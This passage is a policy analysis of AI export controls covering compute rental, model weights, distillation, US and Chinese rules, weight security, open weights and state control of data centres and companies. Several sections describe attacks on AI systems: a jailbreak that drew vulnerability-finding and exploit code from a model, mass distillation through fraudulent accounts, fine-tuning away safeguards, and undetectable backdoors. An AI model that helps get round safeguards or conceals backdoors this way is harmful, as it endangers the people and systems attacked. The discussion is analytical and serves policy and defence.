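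Customers could also evade the rule by splitting work between unrelated providers. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten cloud companies and have 7,000, about nine times the threshold, without any one provider exceeding it. Training a single large model this way is difficult because the chips have to exchange results constantly and connections between distant sites are slow. But in 2024 Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters, a small model by current standards, on machines spread across three continents. Many other tasks, such as running separate experiments, generating training data or answering users' questions, require almost no communication between sites.

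If the customer used its own software to join the ten sites, they might count as linked data centres, but none of the operators would know about the others. Eastland reports that Nvidia will require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can locate the chips, but tracking the chips would not reveal the connection between the sites either.

To detect split rentals, a government would need to collect reports from many providers and match customers by their ultimate owners. The US government could require such reports from American companies by law. For a locally owned data centre in Malaysia or Sweden, it would need the host government's help or would have to make reporting another condition for receiving chips.

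## Model weights: controlling something that can be copied

When a cloud rental ends, the customer may leave with a trained model. The model is a file of weights, and most export control methods work badly on files.

### How long it takes to move a model

A model with one trillion parameters (the learned numbers), stored at 8 bits each, fills one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A 1-gigabit-per-second line can transfer it in 8,000 seconds, or about two hours and 13 minutes, and a 10-gigabit line can do so in about 13 minutes. Storing each parameter in 4 bits halves both times, usually with a small loss of quality.

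At least two developers have lost control of their weights. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted the file on a public forum. In January 2024 a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither developer could recall the file. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security gave this as a reason for controlling weights, since thieves can copy them and send them "anywhere in the world instantaneously".

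A thief still needs chips to run a stolen model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding a one-terabyte model takes 13 of them, which cost about $390,000 at $30,000 each. That price would deter a casual thief but not a company or an intelligence service.

### Four things a rule can control

A rule about AI models can control the weight file itself or access to a model that stays on the developer's servers. Controlling the file matters most if officials fear that a foreign government will run the model unobserved. Access rules determine who may send questions to the model, which most customers do through a website or an API (a connection that lets one program use another).

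A rule can also cover the knowledge needed to train a model, such as source code, training methods and the design of the computing cluster. This knowledge is partly in documents and partly in people's heads. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, took no model, but in January 2026 a US jury convicted him of stealing files about the company's AI chips and supercomputing software for the benefit of Chinese firms.

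Finally, a rule can try to prevent distillation, in which a developer copies a model's abilities through its answers. The developer sends a strong model a large number of questions, records the answers, and trains its own "student" model to find those answers more likely. For a question x and an answer made up of the tokens (words or parts of words) y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

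where p is the probability that the student gives to each next token. The strong model's weights never leave its owner's servers, and each exchange looks much like ordinary use.

Anthropic said in February 2026 that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, the total would be about 16 billion, roughly a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained V3. Distillation on this scale can't replace pretraining, but it can pass on particular skills, such as writing code, which need far fewer examples. Nobody outside these companies can say how much of their progress it explains.

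The US government took up the complaint in April 2026. China's foreign ministry called the accusation "utterly groundless", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). In July, senior US officials threatened to investigate Chinese companies over distillation and perhaps sanction them for stealing intellectual property. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) accused the officials of politicising technology and trade. Theft makes sense as the ground for sanctions, because export law is poorly suited to restricting answers that a developer sells to the public.

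Technical defences are limited too. Secure hardware protects only the weights file, which distillation doesn't require, although *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists it with watermarks and model fingerprints as a defence against both extraction and distillation. Watermarks are more promising. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) showed that a statistical pattern hidden in one model's text could be detected in a second model even when only 5 percent of the second model's training text came from the first. This helps to prove copying, but only after the second model has been trained.

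### Category 4E091

The United States has had one general control on weights. Category 4E091 of the Commerce Control List, part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* notes that officials would have reviewed licence applications with a presumption of denial.

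The requirement applied worldwide, with an exception for companies based in the United States and its 18 closest partners. Those companies could keep the weights in an unrestricted third country if the building met the rule's security conditions. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* also extended the foreign direct product rule to weights that a developer produced abroad on controlled chips, including modified versions of an existing model. A French company that trained a large closed model in Paris on Nvidia chips would therefore have needed American permission to send its own weights to an Indian customer. Cloud providers that helped a customer from outside the partner countries train such a model were supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export it.

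The rule deliberately left two large gaps. It placed no new restriction on access through apps and APIs, so the Indian customer could have used the French model over the internet. It also exempted open-weight models. The Bureau of Industry and Security described this as its general practice and cited a July 2024 report in which another Commerce agency found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights.

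Under the exemption, a developer needed a licence to send a closed model to one bank in Mumbai, but not to publish the same file for everyone, including the Chinese army. Few developers would give away a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train just to avoid applying for a licence. The exemption weakened the controls more in the case of a company such as Meta, which was already publishing its best models.

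Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, according to Pillsbury. The November 2026 rule, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), states that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", so nobody learned whether its control on model weights worked. Holland & Knight confirm that the new rule removed both 4E091 and the foreign direct product rule for weights. By then the Commerce Department had used another method to control a model, applying it to something 4E091 deliberately did not cover.

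### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

Three days later, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign person could have either model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. US export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export".

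Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. A login gives a company an email address and perhaps a payment card and a rough location, which may not distinguish a German engineer in Boston from her American neighbour. The company therefore switched both models off for everyone but kept its other models available. Customers had the same problem within their own organisations. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned them to look for any internal tool or automated agent that passed a foreign colleague's requests to the models.

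The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak) and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and the flaws minor, and that withdrawing a model over such a finding would stop nearly all new releases if everyone were held to that standard. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested could produce the same exploit code, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5, and Kimi K2.7, from the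 Chinese company Moonshot.

Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, so its account warrants some caution. Still, its claim about the other models is specific, and anyone with the Amazon report could check it. If it is right, the order kept foreigners from an ability that a Chinese company already offered them. The government's better argument concerns the underlying model, Mythos 5. Anthropic itself described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and nearly all human experts, so officials could reasonably ask whether one small gap in the safeguards meant larger ones. But no tester had found a jailbreak that gave broad access to those abilities.

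On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5. So the version with fewer safeguards became available again first, to American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The same day, at the government's request, another developer limited the first release of its new models to a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials.

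On 30 June the Commerce Department ended the licence requirement that had in effect forced a recall of Fable 5, and the model returned on 1 July. Bove (2026) reported in Fortune that Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked a larger number of harmless coding requests. In return for the lifting of the controls, Anthropic accepted closer supervision, promising officials early access to important new models, fast reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

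The legal basis was weak. The letter relied on a power in the 2018 export control act over "emerging or foundational technologies" and on a rule against diversion to foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown see factual grounds for concern about foreign intelligence services, given what the models can do. But the military-intelligence rule names particular countries, such as China and Russia, and nobody had used it before to require licences for every foreigner worldwide.

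The letter also treated the use of a model over the internet as a release of technology. The department had taken the opposite view of hosted software for years. Users of Fable 5 received answers, not the weights. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify that item. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers.

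The 18 days of lost service had a disproportionate effect abroad. Foreign customers had done nothing wrong, and their governments had no say. When China proposed its own controls in October, the Associated Press recalled the June order in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, carried by Boston 25 News. In it, Gary Ng, an economist at the French bank Natixis, said the world was becoming more fragmented "in access to technologies" as well as in trade.

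### China's draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export control catalogue. Six would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm. Consultation closed on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the list as a proposal. Since 16 October, though, companies have already had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts licensing a model's weights to a foreign user as such an export.

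For large models, the licence would cover the source code, architecture and training methods as well as the weights. A model would fall under it if it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten on some measure of performance or use.

The first test matches the American threshold, but no released Chinese model had reached it by 20 October. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Four had passed two trillion parameters. These two facts fit together because many Chinese developers use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a fraction of the parameters work on each token. A common estimate of training operations is

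operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, one of the four, has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time, according to its name. Alibaba would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, 12 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. A parameter threshold therefore covers the leading Chinese models that an operations threshold misses, but a developer could avoid it by limiting a model to 1.9 trillion parameters.

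The draft would also ban exports of models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" and require licences for those trained on "important data", which the cyberspace regulator defines broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. A model with no more than 0.1 percent important data could be exempt from this licence requirement if it met further conditions.

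Whether a Chinese developer needs an export licence depends on how the model reaches the customer as well as on its size. Suppose a developer in Hangzhou has an unpublished model with 2.4 trillion parameters and a client in São Paulo. If the client uses it over the internet from servers in China, the developer needs no licence. Putting the model on servers in Brazil counts as an export, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The ministry promises automatic licences if the Chinese company built and runs the data centre, but the developer would apparently need an ordinary licence to use a rented American cloud. The controls would not apply if the developer had already published the weights.

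The rules are less clear about the first publication of a new model. The exemption covers technology "already in the public domain", in the words of Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, while open-source development gets automatic licences on registration. So a developer could probably still publish a covered model but would have to tell the government first, and officials could later make the licence less automatic.

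| | US category 4E091 | US order of June 2026 | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight file | licence above 10²⁶ operations | licence for two named models | licence if any of three tests is met |
| Access over the internet | free | licence for every foreigner | free |
| Training knowledge | not covered | unclear | covered |
| Published weights | exempt | none existed | exempt once public |
| Distillation | not covered | impossible while access was off | not covered |

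*The rows on distillation and on the June order's reach follow from the terms of each measure.*

The Chinese ministry says its main aim is to prevent misuse, and the draft does ban exports of AI that writes malicious code to attack critical systems. But the rules for large models look more like protection of trade secrets, which is also how ChinaTalk classifies them. Selling access earns money abroad while keeping the valuable weights in China. The June order had the opposite priority, because a hacker can do harm with access alone.

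Chinese developers have already become more careful. Ding and Anderson reported in November, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models and that Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. The draft may have contributed to these changes, though Alibaba also has an obvious commercial reason to stop giving its best model away.

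### Keeping the file from thieves

Export rules don't stop theft, so the protection of closed weights depends mostly on the developer's security. The usual standard for judging that security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. The report describes 38 ways to steal a model, from bribing an employee to breaking into the building, and defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop.

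| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs |
| SL2 | professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | criminal syndicates and disloyal employees |
| SL4 | ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | those states' highest-priority operations |

Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025 to protect against criminals and other non-state attackers, but the standard does not cover states or sophisticated insiders. One measure limits how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights, so a large file takes a long time to steal. At 1 megabit per second, the one-terabyte model would take about 93 days to copy out instead of two hours, which gives security staff time to notice. The limit has to apply to individual servers, because a popular service as a whole may send out more than a terabyte of answers a day.

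Nevo and colleagues thought no company could reach SL5 without government help. Intelligence agencies know which foreign groups are attacking and how, and they can test a company's defences with methods close to those real attackers use. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told agencies to work with developers against hackers and insiders. Such help tends to bring government influence, as Anthropic's promises of June 2026 suggest.

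Model weights are harder to secure when they are hosted abroad because somebody else controls the building. Developers still want to host there, since nearby servers respond faster and many foreign customers need their data to stay in the country. Category 4E091 would have made security conditions compulsory for the largest closed models. Since its repeal, developers have had to write such conditions into their contracts.

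Chips can help by decrypting the weights only inside a sealed part of the processor, so that the data centre's staff cannot read them. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which broke several such systems with less than $1,000 of equipment. The attacker needed physical access to the server, which the owner of a foreign data centre has.

### Should governments restrict open weights?

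Security levels do not protect a model that its developer gives away. The case for restricting open weights starts with users' ability to remove the safeguards. Gomes cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that a few dozen training examples can do this within minutes. The developer also cannot see how people then use the model, or withdraw the file if somebody discovers a dangerous use. By contrast, Anthropic could fix Fable 5 in two weeks because every user reached it through servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had already used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

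Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, opposes restriction without alternatives and argues that closed models can also have their safeguards removed. In 2024 Qi and colleagues removed those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own retraining service, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents. The point is true, but closed models are still easier to control, because OpenAI can inspect retraining requests or close the service, and nobody can do that for a downloaded file.

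Gomes's argument about buyers is stronger. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and nine of those offer no AI chips. Few countries can train a large model, but a hospital or ministry almost anywhere can download a smaller one, adapt it to its own language and keep its data at home. If governments block such downloads, he expects people to turn to unapproved tools and to suppliers outside Western rules, which would reduce oversight.

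Shortly after the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, Grogan (2026) reached a similar conclusion about governments in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, arguing that a state that holds the weights can use a model on its own terms, whatever the vendor later decides. The order of June 2026 provided an example three months later. A foreign company using a downloaded model was unaffected that weekend, while one that had built its software around Fable 5 had to find a replacement by Monday.

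This independence covers only the version already on the buyer's machines, which slowly falls behind without updates. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, points out that Indian companies that rely on DeepSeek and Qwen now face uncertainty about future releases.

The risk from an open model depends on its abilities, though both sides often argue as if all open models were alike. A small model that translates hospital letters gives a buyer most of the independence Gomes has in mind and adds little to what criminals can already do. Publishing a model with the abilities of Mythos 5 would give attackers and defenders the same tools on the same day. If defenders got access some months before the weights became public, they could repair many of the flaws the model would find. That supports testing before publication and a waiting period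 for the most capable models, but gives little support to a general ban. A delay would only help if the main developers in both the United States and China observed it, because weights published anywhere can be copied worldwide.

### Checking a downloaded model

Buyers of open weights often get them from a public library, where anyone can upload a modified copy under a new name. The simplest check is a hash, a short code computed from the whole file. Changing a single bit changes the code, so if a buyer's hash matches the one the developer published, the buyer has the developer's file. A digital signature also proves who published it. Neither check shows that the model is safe or helps if no known developer has vouched for the file.

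Buyers can also check that the file contains only numbers. A file in pickle, an older format for storing models, can run a hidden program when a user opens it. The newer safetensors format prevents this.

Analysts can compare the weights in a file of unknown origin with those of known models. Retraining usually changes the weights only a little, so a renamed copy tends to resemble its parent. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in a Huawei model and one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and concluded that Huawei had built on Alibaba's work. Huawei denied it. Such a result justifies further investigation but isn't proof, because similar designs and training data can also produce similar patterns. The method can't reveal distillation, since a student model may have a completely different structure from its teacher.

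A weights file does not record how the developer made the model. Anyone can count the parameters in a published model, so outsiders can check it against China's two-trillion-parameter test. But they can only estimate the number of training operations, and they generally cannot tell whether the training data included a given country's "important data". Regulators who use tests based on training operations or data depend on the developer's own records.

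A buyer also cannot rule out a backdoor like the ones Hubinger and colleagues trained into their models. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can plant a backdoor that no practical number of queries will reveal. Inspecting the weights may catch some backdoors, but they also described simple kinds of model in which even inspection fails. A careful buyer therefore limits what the model can do, for instance by running it without an internet connection and having a person approve any code it writes before it is used.

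## Private ownership and the tools it leaves to governments

The US relies on private companies to carry out its rules on chips, cloud compute and model weights. Nvidia applies for the licences, data-centre operators check their customers, and Anthropic had to switch off its own models in June 2026. Few governments could do this work themselves, because companies own most of the world's AI hardware and employ the people who run it.

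### Who owns the computing power

Five American companies held an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about 25 percent, equal to some 5 million H100s, most of it in chips Google designed for itself. Epoch AI estimates chip ownership from chipmakers' sales, company accounts and analysts' reports.

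| Owner | Share of AI computing power |
|---|---|
| Google | about 25% |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together | about 46% |
| Chinese companies | just over 5% |
| Everyone else | about 24% |

*Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025; the second and fourth rows follow by subtraction.*

The last row includes other American companies, such as CoreWeave and xAI, so the full American share is above 71 percent. The Chinese figure covers companies based in mainland China, whether or not the state owns them. It leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

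Many of the heaviest users of AI chips own very few. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic 1.2 million, nearly all of them rented. If Google's 5 million are a quarter of the world total, Chinese companies together own a little over 1 million, so OpenAI probably used more computing power than all Chinese companies owned. The figures are rough. The range for OpenAI is 1.25 to 2.2 million, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that some chips counted under one company belong partly to outside investors.

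*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that governments and universities' share of the computing power in AI supercomputers fell from about 60 percent in 2019 to about 15 percent in 2025, while companies' share rose from under 40 percent to about 80 percent.

Public spending is unlikely to reverse this. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) forecasts that the same five American companies will make more than $700 billion of capital investments in 2026, much of it for AI. In July the European Commission invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", large AI data centres that will receive up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments. At about $1.17 to the euro, the five companies would spend that much roughly every six days. The €10 billion is only one programme, and the companies' figure also covers things like Amazon's warehouses, but these differences are too small to account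 for the gap.

### Location, ownership, operation and jurisdiction

A Singaporean company can own a data centre in Malaysia, fill it with Nvidia chips and hire an American firm to run it. The governments of Singapore, Malaysia and the United States then each have some authority over the data centre, but their powers differ.

| Tie to a country | What that country's government can do |
|---|---|
| Location | grant or refuse permits and electricity, inspect the site, seize it |
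| Ownership | give orders to the parent company, block or force a sale |
| Operation | order the operator to hand over data or cut off a customer |
| Chip technology | refuse further chips, attach conditions to those it allows |

A country has authority over what is on its territory (the territorial principle) and over its own citizens and companies abroad (the nationality principle). In Stargate UAE, a data-centre project in Abu Dhabi announced in 2025, the Emirati company G42 builds the site, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, and Nvidia supplies the chips. The Emirati police can enter the building, but the US government has authority over the companies running the machines and over the supply of new ones. Its authority over supply remains even when local companies own and operate a site. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing AI models for robots and factories, plans a cluster of about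 27,500 Nvidia chips, and Brookings points out that relying on them exposes the project to US jurisdiction.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) measures how often foreign companies operate a country's data centres, using public information on 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States, worth about $360 billion. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, which made up 48 percent of the total value. Among projects described as being for AI, their share by value was 56 percent. Chinese companies operated 5 percent of all projects by value. Another 36 percent by value had no identifiable operator, so American companies accounted for about three-quarters of the value of projects with a known operator. These shares are uncertain because the data end in 2024 and cover China poorly, and project value is only a proxy for computing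 power.

A national data centre programme can therefore put machines on a country's territory without giving the country control of them. Researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities recommend counting computing power separately by territory, by the nationality of the data centre's owner and by the nationality of the chip vendor. A country may have a lot of computing power on its territory but no domestic data centre owners or chip vendors.

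### Lessons from nuclear power and telephones

Governments have controlled dangerous or vital technologies before, either by owning them or by licensing a few operators.

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government ownership of all fissionable material and the plants that produced it. Companies could run reactors under licence from 1954 but could not own the fuel until 1964. Government ownership was easy to establish because the government had built the industry itself during the war and had almost nothing to buy. To own AI compute in the same way today, it would have to acquire the equivalent of about 14 million H100 chips from five companies, which also use them for advertising, search and online shopping.

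Nuclear regulators' practice of accounting for material applies better to AI. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that most AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, so a government could track most of it. But an inspector who finds all the chips in place still doesn't know what they are calculating, whereas a nuclear inspector mostly needs to know where the enriched uranium is and how much there is.

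Many European states owned their telephone companies outright, while the United States licensed private ones. Licensing gave regulators power because operators needed radio frequencies and permission to lay cables. In October 2021 the US Federal Communications Commission used that power to revoke China Telecom's right to operate in the United States. Cloud companies generally need no comparable licence, but they do need electricity, and Ireland sets conditions on supplying it to data centres. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) reports that data centres used 22 percent of the country's electricity in 2024. The Irish regulator now requires new ones to provide generation or storage to match their demand. This requirement protects the grid but does not affect who rents the chips.

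Telephone companies also had a duty to serve everyone on equal terms. Cloud companies usually have no such duty, so they can turn customers away.

### Licences and investment screening

Export control is the closest thing the AI industry has to an operating licence, and the US government uses it to obtain concessions unrelated to the chips. In July 2026 it let the Emirati government and certain companies receive advanced chips without individual licences. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) mentions the Emirates' promises to prevent diversion and their commitment to matching investments in American data centres. The legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives officials wide discretion. A company that needs new chips every year has much more reason to respect such conditions than one that already has all the chips it wants. Officials may also drop a condition agreed in one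 trade deal when they negotiate the next.

Investment screening applies when someone buys a company. In the United States an interagency committee, CFIUS, reviews foreign purchases and can recommend that the president block them. The telecoms crash showed how screening can affect sales of infrastructure. Marciniak recounts that investment by listed American telecoms companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion by 2002. Global Crossing, which owned undersea cables, went bankrupt. A Hong Kong bidder withdrew after US officials raised security concerns, and a Singaporean buyer won approval only after signing a security agreement. If AI investment collapsed in the same way, data centres would be sold cheaply, and governments would use screening to decide which foreigners could buy them.

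Screening has little effect on a foreign company that builds a new data centre instead of buying one, and in many countries it came too late for important deals. The Chinese company Wingtech took control of the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia in 2019, but the Dutch screening law, which took effect in 2023, covers deals only as far back as September 2020. Britain acted faster after Nexperia bought a chip factory in Newport, Wales, in 2021. In November 2022, British ministers used a new law to make Nexperia sell at least 86 percent of it.

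### Purchasing and competition law

A government that buys AI services can set terms in the contract without new legislation. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would standardise such terms. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* describes four levels of sovereignty, with stricter demands for European ownership and local hosting as the work becomes more sensitive.

American companies have responded with "sovereign" versions of their products. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a survey by Stanford University's research institute HAI, finds that offers from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI can increase local control over data and computing, but often shift a country's dependence rather than remove it. For example, a ministry may still rely on the American company for software updates. A buyer with few alternatives also has little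 power to set purchasing terms, and a supplier with many other customers can refuse them, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon.

Competition authorities can fine companies that abuse a dominant position and block mergers that would create one. They can also review a foreign merger if the companies sell enough in their market. Nvidia gave up its $40 billion purchase of Arm, a British chip designer, in February 2022 after the US Federal Trade Commission sued to stop it and British and EU authorities opened in-depth investigations. Akimitsu argues that competition authorities cannot reach the most concentrated stages of the AI supply chain, because those are in foreign or state hands. This is too strong for mergers, but it holds better for a monopoly that grew without one, such as ASML's, because an American or Japanese court would have little hope of making a Dutch company split itself up.

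Enforcing competition law is also slow, and regulators judge whether a company harms competition, which reveals little about security. Governments can use the law to apply pressure in a trade dispute, too. In September 2025, while Chinese and American officials were holding trade talks in Madrid, China's market regulator announced that Nvidia had broken conditions attached to its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli networking company.

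### Cloud companies as intermediaries

Reporting duties place little burden on governments because data-centre operators already hold most of the information. Richardson and colleagues discuss a proposal under which operators would keep records of how much computing power each customer used, check developers' statements about their training runs against those records, and cut off customers that broke the law.

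Some governments have begun by seeking records from data centres. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA. Comparing the two would reveal some kinds of cheating. For example, 10,000 H100s with cooling draw around 13 megawatts, so a site that imported that many but uses 3 megawatts has probably sent some elsewhere. The comparison would not show who rents the chips that stay.

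Using cloud companies as inspectors also creates a conflict of interest. Marciniak observes that these companies supply infrastructure, develop models, invest in other developers and compete with their own customers. Google, for instance, rents computing power to Anthropic and competes with it. If the law required Google to examine Anthropic's training runs, Google would learn its rival's plans. A government could limit this conflict by having cloud companies report only the quantity of computing power used and sending its own inspectors to examine anything more detailed.

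### Public stakes and revenue shares

A government can also become a part-owner. In August 2025 the US government took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion, mostly grants it had already promised under the CHIPS Act. It received no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters, so the stake gives it a financial interest and perhaps influence, but few formal powers. A "golden share" gives a government veto powers but no share of the profits. The US government obtained one when Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, and it lets the president block decisions such as moving the headquarters or production abroad. No similar arrangement exists at the large cloud companies.

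Revenue shares, such as the 15 percent agreed for the H20 and the 25 percent charge on H200s, give a government income without ownership. They also create a conflict of interest, because the government earns more when the company sells more but must decide which sales are too dangerous. A government that owns shares in a company may also hesitate to enforce competition law or safety rules against it. Both problems make it harder for allies to believe that an approval or refusal was based on security alone, though neither proves that a particular decision was corrupt.

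### Nexperia

Emergency powers let a government give a company direct orders or take control of it. Most countries have such powers, usually written for war or shortages. The best recent example involves Nexperia, which makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics, not AI chips.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act of 1952, which no minister had used before. The order barred any change to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business or staff for a year, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), but production could continue. The Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) cites serious governance failures and the danger that Nexperia's products would be unavailable in an emergency.

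The day before, the US Commerce Department had extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed company. Wingtech had been on the list since December 2024, so the change would have covered Nexperia. Court papers showed that US officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to get an exemption. Karremans denied acting under American pressure.

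Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, also lost control of the company through a court. On 1 October some of Nexperia's managers went to the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court for company disputes, alleging that chief executive Zhang Xuezheng, who founded Wingtech, favoured Chinese companies connected to him. The court acted the same day, according to the law firm CMS. It suspended Zhang, appointed an independent director and placed Wingtech's shares under administration.

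Within days, China banned exports of Nexperia's chips. The company made most of its wafers in Europe but sent many of them to Dongguan, in southern China, where workers cut them into chips and packaged them. Carmakers ran short of chips. The Chinese subsidiaries stopped taking instructions from the Dutch headquarters, which in turn stopped sending them wafers. On 19 November, after China had begun to allow chip exports again, the minister suspended his order. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) calls the suspension a constructive step.

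The court's measures have lasted more than a year, compared with 50 days for the emergency order. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber upheld the measures and ordered an investigation because it found valid reasons to doubt how Nexperia had handled a conflict of interest (Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*). This finding lends some support to the minister's worry about governance, although the investigation has not yet established wrongdoing.

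In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia and three executives in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* reports that the court has frozen Nexperia's shares in five Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029, and that Nexperia China has been lining up domestic wafer suppliers. Wingtech's own revenue fell by more than 90 percent in the first half of 2026, and its auditor could not verify 57 percent of its assets, most of which are in parts of Nexperia it cannot enter.

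In November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber placed new restrictions on Wingtech's dealings with Nexperia's management (Yicai Global, *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*, 2026). The court-appointed officials began looking for investors to take a stake (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026). That month Nexperia also sued Wingtech and Zhang for an amount Wingtech put at $2 billion (The Standard, *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*). Wingtech says the officials proposed leaving it in charge of the Chinese business and a minority owner of the rest, which it called "an expropriation of Wingtech's legitimate investment" in a filing (quoted in Global Times, *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*). The officials deny planning to divide the company, but in practice it has been divided since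 October 2025.

After the minister used a law meant to prevent shortages, a shortage occurred. He may still have been right to act if the alternative was the gradual transfer of the factories and know-how to China, but nobody can now check whether it was. The case shows more clearly that borders limit a government's power to seize a company. The Dutch authorities gained control of the headquarters, the patents and the European factories, but not the packaging plant in China.

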